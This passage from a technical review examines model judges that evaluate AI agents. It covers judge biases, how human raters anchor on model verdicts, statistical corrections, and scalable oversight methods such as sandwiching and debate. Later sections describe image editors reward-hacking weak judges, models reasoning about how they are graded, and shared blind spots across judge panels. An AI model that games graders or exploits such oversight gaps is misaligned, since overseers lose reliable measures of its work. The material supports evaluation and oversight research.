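Cai and colleagues tested five short additions to the prompt. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers worked best. With this instruction, judges rejected 25% more wrong answers than with the explanation alone, for example 35 out of 100 instead of 28. Telling judges to work out their own answer first increased rejections of wrong answers by 13%. The effects varied so much between judges that each one needs its own test. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's correct rejection rate by 23 percentage points but slightly lowered that of InternVL3.5-8B.

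Training can also reduce length bias. Chen and colleagues, who built M-JudgeBench, created about 13,000 training pairs that mixed short and long reasoning with correct and wrong answers. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 24.7% on the benchmark's length tests before training and 26.2% after training on 142,000 ordinary preference pairs. Adding reinforcement learning that included the new pairs raised its score to 44.5%. But the new pairs closely resemble the test, and the model's score on another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, stayed at about 66%.

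The simplest check for position bias is still to run the judge with the responses in both orders. The main alternative is to train the judge to give consistent verdicts, as with MJ1.

### Single exchanges and multi-turn records

Most of these tests used one question and one or two answers. The table separates those results from measurements on real multi-turn records.

| Bias | Single exchanges | Multi-turn records |
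|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a missing or swapped image, or a missing question | Measured by Lee and colleagues | No direct measurement |
| Preferring the fuller answer | Measured by Zou and colleagues | No direct measurement |
| Length | Measured by Lee and colleagues and in M-JudgeBench | No direct measurement |
| Accepting a plausible explanation | Measured by Cai and colleagues | Measured only after three unrelated text exchanges |
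| Answer order | Measured by Lee and colleagues and on image edits | Only indirect signs in *InterMT* |
| Generous scores | Seen in early tests of weaker judges | Measured against people in the Image Reconstruction Game |
| Favouring its own family | Some evidence | Mixed evidence from the Image Reconstruction Game |
| Agreement bias | Related to the effect of explanations | Measured on agent trajectories |

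The effect of explanations is probably the most important one to test on agent trajectories, because agents often explain what they are doing at every step. Cui and colleagues reported that a judge lost only 1.4 points of accuracy when it also read the agent's full text. That small loss could hide a rise in false passes, because accuracy fell by about the same amount in Cai and colleagues' study while the judges accepted many more wrong answers. A proper test would report the false pass rate with and without the agent's comments.

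Tests with missing images also need adjusting for longer records. Blacking out just the screenshot that shows the agent's mistake is a better test than blacking out every screenshot, which would only show whether the judge detects that the whole visual record is missing. A second trial blacks out an irrelevant screenshot instead. If the judge rejects the run with the full record and still rejects it for the same reason without the decisive screenshot, it must have found the evidence elsewhere or guessed. People would first have to identify the decisive screenshot and check that no other step reveals the same mistake.

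## Dividing the work between model judges and human raters

A biased model judge can still reduce human raters' workload, as long as they review enough of the cases it gets wrong. There are four main ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | What people do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores and people audit | Label a sample | Measuring an average, such as an agent's success rate |
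| The model decides when confident | Decide the remaining items | Every item needs a verdict, and the model's confidence tracks its accuracy |
| People rate first, then see the model's reasons | Rate everything and reconsider | Building a human reference, when raters are likely to miss details |
| The model flags evidence without a verdict | Decide everything, with help | People can judge the evidence but take a long time to find it |

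The first two save the most time. In the other two, people still decide every item, so the benefit has to come from better or faster decisions.

### Rating first, then seeing the model's reasons

Rosset and colleagues tried the third arrangement on 106 trajectories from the agent Fara-7B, nearly all of which had two raters. The raters practised on ten trajectories with known answers. For each test trajectory, they saw the task, the unscored rubric and the recording, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons, and could change their answers.

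After raters read the verifier's reasons, kappa between their labels and the verifier's rose from 0.39 to 0.63. (The 0.58 given earlier is an average over three verifier runs.) Raters changed 34 outcome labels, or 16.6%. To match the verifier, they changed 31 from success to failure and 2 from failure to success. They changed the remaining label to disagree with the verifier. The agent's measured success rate dropped from 27% to 16%. The published rates imply that the number of trajectories with a final human label of success fell from 29 to 17.

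One rater's account suggests that many of these changes corrected real mistakes. The rater had initially rated two runs too highly. In one, the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In the other, it selected weekly house cleaning on one website and then recommended a cleaner from a different source, although nothing showed that this cleaner offered weekly visits.

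A third case is less clear. The agent listed UPS pick-up point services that appeared in none of the screenshots, and the rater at first accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services. They may well have been available, but the rater then adopted the verifier's rule that the recording must support every claim. That may be a good rule, but it is a different standard from the one the rater first applied.

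After seeing the verifier's verdicts, raters mostly changed successes to failures, but this is weak evidence for or against their having deferred to it. The verifier had rejected 18 of the 29 runs that raters initially passed and passed only 4 of the 77 they initially failed, so a rater who always deferred would also have changed mostly successes to failures.

The number of runs that people passed and the verifier rejected fell from 18 to 6, while the number that people rejected and the verifier passed stayed at 4. So raters tended to accept the verifier's judgment when it found a fault, but not when it passed the run. This is suggestive at best, because the second group had only four runs.

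The raters' continued disagreement with each other also shows that they did not all simply copy the verifier. If they had, they would have agreed almost every time, but their agreement rose only from 79.6% to 82.5%. (Their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because a larger share of failures made chance agreement more likely.) It is still unclear how many of the 31 changes were corrections. Some raters might also have found the faults without the verifier, since no group rated a second time without it.

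### How to tell correction from deference

The clearest test of whether people use a model's reasons well or simply defer to it needs items with known answers and a model that is sometimes wrong. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's research, Bridgers (2024) described splitting the results by whether the model was right. People who use its reasons well should improve when it is right and do no worse when it is wrong, while those who defer will do worse in the second case.

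Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with X-rays in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Ninety-four radiographers and students looked for injuries or disease, gave an answer, then saw a heatmap and a diagnosis from an AI that was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The feedback improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students examined images that showed an injury or disease. Deferring to the AI when it was wrong would have made people less accurate than before, so the lack of improvement in those cases doesn't by itself prove deference.

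A similar experiment with agent trajectories could divide human raters into four groups. After the raters gave a first verdict, one group would see the judge's real reasons, and another would see equally fluent but false objections to runs that had succeeded. A third would learn only which screenshot to look at again, and a fourth would take a second look without any help. Experts who had not seen the model's verdicts would establish the true outcomes beforehand. If raters accepted false objections about as often as true ones, they would be deferring to the judge. If the screenshot alone produced most of the corrections, raters would not need the judge's verdict.

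### When people see the suggestion first

People who see a suggestion before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in a text-only experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main test, five people sorted each of 200 quotations about health and vaccination into themes, with or without labels suggested by GPT-4. Their majority verdict included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 81–87% when they could see the suggestions. Telling them that the labels came from an AI made little difference.

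GPT-4's suggested labels didn't save people time, though people felt more confident in their answers. The labels also changed what a reader would conclude from the data. People who saw them found 19 quotations about basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 4 for those working alone.

GPT-4 also looked like a much better annotator when Schroeder and colleagues tested it against labels it had influenced. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true labels found, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The same problem affects any judge whose human reference comes from raters who have seen its verdicts. The Universal Verifier's independent agreement is 0.39. The higher score, 0.63, is a better guide to its accuracy only if most of the changed labels were corrections.

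Expertise doesn't remove anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), another text-only study, expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Both studies involved themes that people can reasonably interpret differently, so they show that the labels moved towards the model's, but not that they got worse.

The harm is easier to see with medical images, which often have a known answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

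In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience protected readers more fully from false AI findings. These findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change the ratings of very experienced readers.

People can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from an AI rather than a human. These readers knew their job was to check someone else's work, which may have made them more careful.

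None of these studies used long recordings, where anchoring could be stronger because raters must search through dozens of screenshots to check a suggestion but can accept it with no effort. Asking raters for a verdict before they see the model's suggestion adds little work and gives the researcher a label that the model has not influenced.

### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's main study of rater assistance is also text-only. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. These outputs were separate, so the researchers could show different combinations to different groups.

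One study focused on 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, and people working alone were right on 69.3%. The only kind of help that reliably improved people's accuracy was showing them the search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict, which raised it to 73.3%.

Splitting the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict, hidden or visible, was correct shows why. With the quotations alone, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 84–86% where the assistant was right but fell significantly below the unaided group's where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

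Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, in which people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This neither misled nor helped them.

In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, showing quotations as evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy. A team that adopts an assistant should therefore keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

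An agent's trajectory has no web sources to quote, so raters would instead see a few screenshots for each criterion in the rubric. The Universal Verifier already selects these, and raters could receive them without its scores. However, the model could leave out the screenshot that shows the fault. Raters therefore need access to the complete recording, and some should judge it without the selected screenshots so that researchers can see what the selection misses.

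Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not make human raters more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking a computer-use agent's work. With an ordinary list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large consequences. With a new interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence is a concern because a rater who feels sure has less reason to look again.

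### Passing on the uncertain cases

The 280 sentences came from a larger experiment in which the model handled the easy items. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, people decided by majority vote instead.

The model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. Giving people the hard 15% of the sentences and leaving the rest to the model raised accuracy to 89.3%, because people were right on 71.3% of those and the model on 60.5%.

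Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters had evidence from the assistant. Part of this further gain may come from practice, since many of the raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. Unassisted raters in the last round, who were also more practised, brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

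A model judge's confidence may be a poor guide to which agent runs need human review. Andrade and colleagues' voting test suggests that the judge often makes the same mistake each time. If confidence were measured by agreement across repeated verdicts, the judge would seem confident in these mistakes, and the runs would never reach a human rater. *VeriCUA* uses a more promising signal, since it gives no verdict when it can't find enough evidence, and the verdicts it did give were usually right.

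Before using either signal, a team should have people label some of the model's confident cases as well as its uncertain ones. The confident passes deserve the most attention, because agreement bias makes false passes more likely than false failures. The team also has to check that people do better than the model on the cases it refers to them, since human raters may disagree most on those cases.

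### Auditing a sample

To measure how often an agent succeeds, people can label a random sample of cases and use those labels to correct the judge's estimate of the overall success rate. They don't need to settle every uncertain case.

A random sample may contain few of the cases that matter, so auditors often choose equal numbers of passes and rejections and then have to weight the results. In the earlier example, 220 of the 1,000 sessions were successful. A second, stricter judge with the Universal Verifier's rates on the Microsoft set would pass 68% of successes and 1% of failures. It would pass about 157 sessions, of which 95% were actually successful, and reject about 843, of which 8.4% were actually successful.

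An audit of 50 passes and 50 rejections would find about 52 successes, but 52% overstates the overall success rate because passes make up half of the audit and only 15.7% of the sessions. Weighting each group's success rate by its share of the sessions gives 0.157 × 95% + 0.843 × 8.4%, or 22%.

The same mistake can distort comparisons between systems. Four people labelled 168 images for *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), with seven images for each combination of experimental condition and judge score. Without weights, the estimate of the judge's bias in one condition was off by more than 0.38 on a three-level scale.

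*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for their work, used this kind of audit to adjust its main result. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, an expert labelled 50 runs in which the judge had reported a violation and 50 in which it had not. The expert confirmed 36 of the reported violations and found none that the judge had missed. After weighting, the judge had correctly cleared 90.5% of the runs without violations.

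When the researchers corrected the agents' scores, they assumed the judge had caught every violation. That is the best single estimate, but finding no missed violations among the 50 cleared runs checked is still compatible with missed violations in up to 7% of all the runs the judge had cleared.

### Correcting the pass rate with known error rates

The first judge in the 1,000-session example passes 95% of successes and 40% of failures. If the true success rate is p, its pass rate should be

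pass rate = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p).

The judge passed 52.1% of the sessions. Solving for p gives

p = (0.521 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.121 / 0.55 = 0.22.

Even when a judge reports a 52% pass rate, correction can recover the true overall rate of 22%, but it can't identify which 312 of the judge's 521 passes are wrong.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to convert a limit on the true success rate into a limit on the judge's pass rate. If a developer requires a success rate of at least 30%, this judge would have to pass at least 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 56.5% of sessions.

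Small mistakes in the error rates can greatly change the estimated success rate. If the researchers put the false pass rate at 35% instead of 40%, they would estimate that the agent succeeds 28.5% of the time. At 45%, their estimate would be 14.2%.

*Noisy but Valid* estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels. If that set had 100 sessions from the example, about 78 would be failures, and the false pass rate would have a margin of error of 11 points. That uncertainty alone could put the corrected success rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%. Counting the successes in the same 100 sessions, without the judge, would give a margin of only 8 points around 22%. Error-rate correction is therefore most useful when a larger validation study has already measured the judge on similar work. If researchers know the error rates only within limits, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly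 Bad Judges* (2026) shows how to include those limits in the estimate.

Correcting for model judges' errors requires error rates measured on data very similar to the data being judged. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used model judges to estimate the share of images in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark with wrong labels. The corrected estimate ranged from 37% to 58%, depending on which other image collection supplied the judges' error rates. When the error rates were measured against human labels, the estimate was 40%, close to the 36% that people found directly.

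Changing the agent can cause the same problem. For example, if we corrected GPT-5's WebVoyager result using the Universal Verifier's error rates for Fara-7B on the Browserbase set, we would get an impossible success rate of 103%.

Researchers can correct scores on a scale in a similar way. *MELISSA* splits long conversations into parts, has a model score them, and learns from human scores how far the model tends to be off. On 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI, this correction more than halved the error. GPT-4o mini with the correction did better than the stronger Claude 3.5 without it. Having a model audit the scores, an optional step, had mixed results because it often changed scores that were already accurate. That such a simple correction worked suggests that these judges could tell better interviews from worse ones but used the scale differently from people. The correction would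 do much less for judges whose scores barely correlate with human scores, like the judges in *InterMT*.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with a judge's verdicts without needing the judge's error rates in advance. People label a random sample, and the judge gives verdicts on that sample and on many other sessions. The estimate is

success rate = H + λ(J − Jₕ),

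where H is the success rate in the human-labelled sample, Jₕ is the judge's pass rate on that same sample, and J is its pass rate on the other sessions. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the judge counts.

Suppose people find 25 successes in 100 sessions. The judge passes 57 of those 100 sessions but only 52% of the sessions people didn't rate, so the sample may have been slightly too easy. To correct for this, we subtract λ times the 5-point difference from 25%. The estimate is then 20% with λ = 1, about 23% with λ = 0.38, and 25% with λ = 0, when the judge has no effect.

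The method avoids bias even with a poor judge. If the judge is too lenient, it is too lenient on both sets of sessions, and the error cancels out on average. But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise. This judge passes 40% of failures, so its pass rate in a sample of 100 varies a good deal by chance, and with λ = 1 all of that noise enters the result.

The best weight depends on how the judge's verdicts vary with the human ones:

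λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / variance of judge verdicts.

This formula assumes that judged sessions are plentiful. In that case, n human labels are worth as much as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would be without the judge, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the human and model verdicts. For the lenient judge, ρ is 0.46 and the best weight is 0.38. For the strict judge, ρ is 0.76 and the best weight is 0.87.

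| Judge | What 100 human labels are worth with λ = 1 | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (passes 95% of successes, 40% of failures) | 74 labels | 126 labels |
| Strict (passes 68% of successes, 1% of failures) | 231 labels | 239 labels |

Using the lenient judge's verdicts without weighting them is worse than not using them at all. Even with the best weight, thousands of its verdicts are worth only about 26 more human labels. The strict judge's verdicts are worth about 139 more, although it rejects almost a third of the successful sessions. At 47 minutes per trajectory, the time Sun and colleagues' team needed, the lenient judge saves about 20 hours and the strict judge about 109. Both estimates are slightly optimistic, because in practice researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same 100 labels.

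### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much a judge can save in some important cases. Let b be the success rate of the system under test and A the share of items on which the judge agrees with the correct verdict. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. This holds for every unbiased method that combines a random sample of yes-or-no labels with the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, however many verdicts there are.

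The condition means the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures. A system that succeeds 90% of the time fails on 100 of 1,000 items. If the judge is wrong on 100 or more of the 1,000 items, its verdicts can't identify the failures very well.

The strict judge does better than this limit because the condition doesn't apply to it. It agrees with the truth on 92% of the sessions, while the agent succeeds on only 22%. Recognising whether this agent has finished is much easier for the judge than finishing is for the agent. The condition doesn't apply to the lenient judge either, since it agrees with the truth on 68% of the sessions. Larger savings are therefore possible but not guaranteed, and the lenient judge is worth only 26 extra labels.

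The value of the same judge can change as agents improve. Suppose 780 of the 1,000 sessions had succeeded, and both judges kept their error rates. The strict judge would be right about 75% of sessions, which is less than the agent's success rate, so the limit would apply. It would add the equivalent of only 45 labels, and the lenient judge would add 58. Rejecting a third of the successes causes few errors when successes are rare, but when most sessions succeed, the wrongly rejected sessions outnumber the real failures.

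High agreement alone does not make a judge useful. If an agent succeeds in 95% of sessions and a judge passes 95% of sessions at random, the judge's verdicts match the actual outcomes in 90.5% of sessions. The judge's average is exactly right, but its verdicts are unrelated to which sessions succeeded, so adding them to human ratings is worth no extra labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

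In tests on text benchmarks, using a model judge could usually, at best, cut the number of expert labels needed by less than half, even for some systems weaker than the judge. On multiple-choice questions, the clear exception was leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 as a judge came close to halving the number of expert labels needed for some chatbots but never did.

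Having the judge report a probability instead of a plain yes or no increased the savings in every comparison the researchers made, though they stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model under test. A specialised judge may make far fewer mistakes than the system it checks, and if it makes half as many, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to four.

The limit also applies to human raters. If crowdworkers are wrong more often than the agent they are rating, even an unlimited number of their verdicts helps no more than doubling the number of expert labels would.

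## Judging models that are more capable or trained against the judge

People, or scripts that people wrote, supplied the right answers in nearly every test described so far, which works only for tasks people can check. On those tasks, a judge that detects whether the work is correct gives the same verdicts as one that predicts whether a person would approve of it, because people approve of correct work. The two differ only where the work fools people, and there the first judge is scored as wrong for disagreeing with the human answer. Agreement of 95% on checkable tasks is therefore equally good evidence that a judge is of either kind.

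On some visual questions, models already do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) asks where objects would be in relation to one another after an imagined movement. On questions about distance, such as how many objects are near another, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The people and the model answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. If one such person wrote the reference answers, a perfect judge would agree with them on only about 71% of these questions.

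The harm grows when a task's output is hard to check by any means. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgment lets their errors through.

### Hiding the answers from the overseers

To study this problem, researchers need tasks that the overseers can't check but somebody else can. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, provides them by placing a model between two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable answers from it without expert help. Experts, who know more, grade the answers only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that was trained on more research than any clinician has read, but also on a lot of outdated research and uninformed posts.

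Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams (MMLU) or about stories of roughly 5,000 words (QuALITY). The story questions had a five-minute limit, which left too little time to read the story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
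|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to ask for exact quotations, which they could look up in the story, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would repeat a claim. A rater checking an agent's work could similarly ask for a particular screenshot.

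The participants' confidence is more worrying. The vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong. An overseer who reviewed only the uncertain answers would miss all of these errors.

The participants' job was also easier than real oversight because they saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five for scoring higher unaided than the model. The exclusions kept the model ahead of the non-experts, as the design requires, but they may have made the assistant look more helpful than it would be for people in general.

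The experiment used only text and a model that is now very old, so it shows that the design is workable but doesn't show how well people can oversee current systems. A multimodal version could use recordings of an agent working in engineering software. People who don't know the software would judge the recordings with help from a model, and their verdicts would be compared with correct ones supplied by engineers.

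The same recordings could test debate, in which one model argues that the run succeeded, another argues that it failed, and each points to screenshots. One side then has an incentive to mislead, which makes the test harder and more realistic. In Jain and colleagues' text study, opposing arguments neither helped nor misled people, so debate may not help much here. Sandwiching also stops working once no expert can supply the answers, so using a method on harder tasks means trusting that it will still work.

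### When the agent is stronger than the judge

Agreement bias was worse with weaker judges and stronger agents. Weak agents often fail in obvious ways, such as repeating one action or ending on an error page, while a stronger agent's failure can look like finished work. In Andrade and colleagues' tests, the same judge caught 63% of failures by an agent with a 22% success rate, but only 47% of failures by an agent with a 47% success rate. The two agents worked on different benchmarks, so differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap.

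Andrade and colleagues conclude that a judge closer to the agent in ability would reduce the bias but not remove it. Even a weaker judge does better with the two-step method, in which it describes success before seeing the work. With this method, Gemini 2.0 still wrongly passed 45% of failures, down from 58%.

More reasoning won't necessarily make up for weak visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 92.4% chance of answering all four variants in a family correctly four times each. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

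About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score for whole families rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

The exam doesn't test judging, but a judge has to read an image correctly before it can assess what an agent did with it. Small error rates on single images can add up over a long trajectory. If a verdict depended on 20 independent readings, each with a 97.8% chance of being right, at least one would be wrong 36% of the time. Most screenshots are probably easier to read than the exam questions, which the researchers chose because models had failed on them.

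People were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, the reverse of the models. This is a reason to have people check the images a judgment depends on, even when a model is better at following the rest of the record.

### Mistakes that models share

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 20% of failed runs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes about 10%. If they all pass the same failed runs, the vote still passes 20%, and the unanimous verdicts look more convincing than a single judge's would.

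*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap, using a metric called κₚ. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would, with independent errors, both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κₚ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

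Nine models then judged free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Across all nine judges, the link between similarity and score remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

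They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. Both results are correlations, measured on text questions with older models. If the trend has continued, a panel of today's best judges is less independent than its mix of developers suggests.

Tests with images show a similar overlap. Before *HumanSightBench* (2026) added GPT-6 Astra, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 visual items in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting items. In one family of spatial questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three variants only 11 times in total.

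Some questions are hard, so models could miss the same ones without sharing a flaw. But questions that are hard for models aren't always hard for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models did no better on questions that all four human testers had solved (89%) than on questions that one tester had missed (93%). An attentive person may therefore catch an error that a panel of models misses.

The 73% figure for visual errors comes from a model judge, Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models under test. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause as Claude Fable 5.2 in 84% of the failures (kappa 0.81). Kelly and colleagues spot-checked the labels but did not validate them against human annotators, so this agreement doesn't rule out errors that the two judges share.

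### Steering an agent with a judge's feedback

A judge's errors matter more once its verdicts change what an agent does. Andrade and colleagues had a judge give agents feedback while they worked on web tasks, desktop tasks, and a simulated task in which a robot had to insert a bent piece into a base and then hang a wrench on it.

| Feedback | Web tasks (VisualWebArena) | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Robot: at least one part done | Robot: both parts done |
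|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 22% | 68% | 24% |
| Plain judge | 46% | 24% | 78% | 16% |
| Two-step judge | 54% | 27% | 72% | 32% |

With the plain judge, the robot completed one part of the task more often but both parts less often. Andrade and colleagues attribute this to agreement bias, since the judge seldom triggered a new plan when the robot needed one. The robot percentages are all consistent with 50 attempts per condition. If so, the drop from 24% to 16% is only four attempts and could easily be chance. The web result is more reliable because it averages three runs over a much larger set of tasks. To get the improvement there, the agent with the two-step judge used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

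In another experiment, the web agent read a verdict after each attempt, wrote notes on what to change and tried again. With correct verdicts from the benchmark's scripts, its success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. With the plain judge it soon stopped improving, and with the two-step judge it gained up to 10.4 points, about half as much as with correct verdicts.

These experiments did not involve retraining any models. They show what an agent loses when a judge overlooks its faults, but the agent had little opportunity to learn which faults the judge overlooks.

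### Training on a judge's scores

Training gives a model that opportunity. The lenient judge described earlier passes 95% of successes and 40% of failures, so it would pass 67.5% of runs by an agent that succeeds half the time. If the agent then happened to produce a kind of failure that this judge passes 90% of the time, such as a neat summary of pages it never opened, training would favour that behaviour. The pass rate would climb towards 90% while the true success rate fell to zero. The original validation couldn't have predicted this, because the 40% was measured on failures the agent made before training rewarded convincing ones.

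*UniWorld-V2* (2025) describes both the benefits and the danger in training image editors. For each picture and instruction, the editor produces a group of edits. A multimodal model that nobody trained for the job compares each edit with the original and assigns a probability to every score from 0 to 5. The reward is the average,

reward = Σ (score × probability of that score),

so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 give 4.4. Training then moves the editor towards edits that scored above their group's average and away from those that scored below it.

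The method raised the score of one image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev], from 3.71 to 4.02 out of 5 on a benchmark that GPT-4.1 graded. People also preferred the trained version, both for how well it followed instructions and for image quality. Their preference is better evidence than the benchmark score, because the editor could have learned to make images that a model scores highly without the images being better. Overall, people preferred the trained version to the more powerful Pro version, though the Pro version's images looked slightly better.

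The judge achieved this even though it matched people's choices on only 74.7% of pairs. The published percentages fit a test of 194 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points. When the same judge was asked to write down a score, instead of having the score read from its probabilities, the match fell to 60.8%. A judge can evidently be wrong on a quarter of comparisons and still improve an editor, as long as training doesn't teach the editor to exploit a pattern in the mistakes.

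With a small judge of 3 billion parameters, the editor hacked the reward, meaning that it scored well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Its edits departed from the original picture. A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced the problem. With both judges, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, a sign that the editor had stopped exploring, while a judge with 32 billion parameters kept them varied. The experiment used single edits. In a longer session, each departure would become the starting point for the next edit, so reward hacking would do more damage.

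Larger judges held up better against these editors, but that doesn't show they would hold up against a much more capable model. Such a model may not need trial and error to find the judge's weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written thoughts about how it will be graded or rewarded. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wants, though this is one user's impression rather than a measurement.

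A team that trains a model on a judge's scores should keep checking the judge's accuracy during training. People can label a fresh random sample of the model's latest work without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge's pass rate rises while the success rate according to the human labels stays flat, the model is probably exploiting the judge. A second judge that plays no part in the reward is a cheaper check, but it may miss the problem if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

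### Judging research proposals

Some work can't be checked against a known correct answer, even by experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the AI safety research proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The test is text-only, so trouble seeing images can't explain the results.

At first, one researcher's preference predicted another's only 53% of the time. After pairs of researchers had discussed their disagreements, the figure was 68%, counting only judgments they felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark keeps only the 92 comparisons with a clear difference in score, and estimated human accuracy on it is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few comparisons, each score has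 a margin of error of about 10 points.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. This sample is tiny, but most pairwise judges do the same task of comparing two responses to one request.

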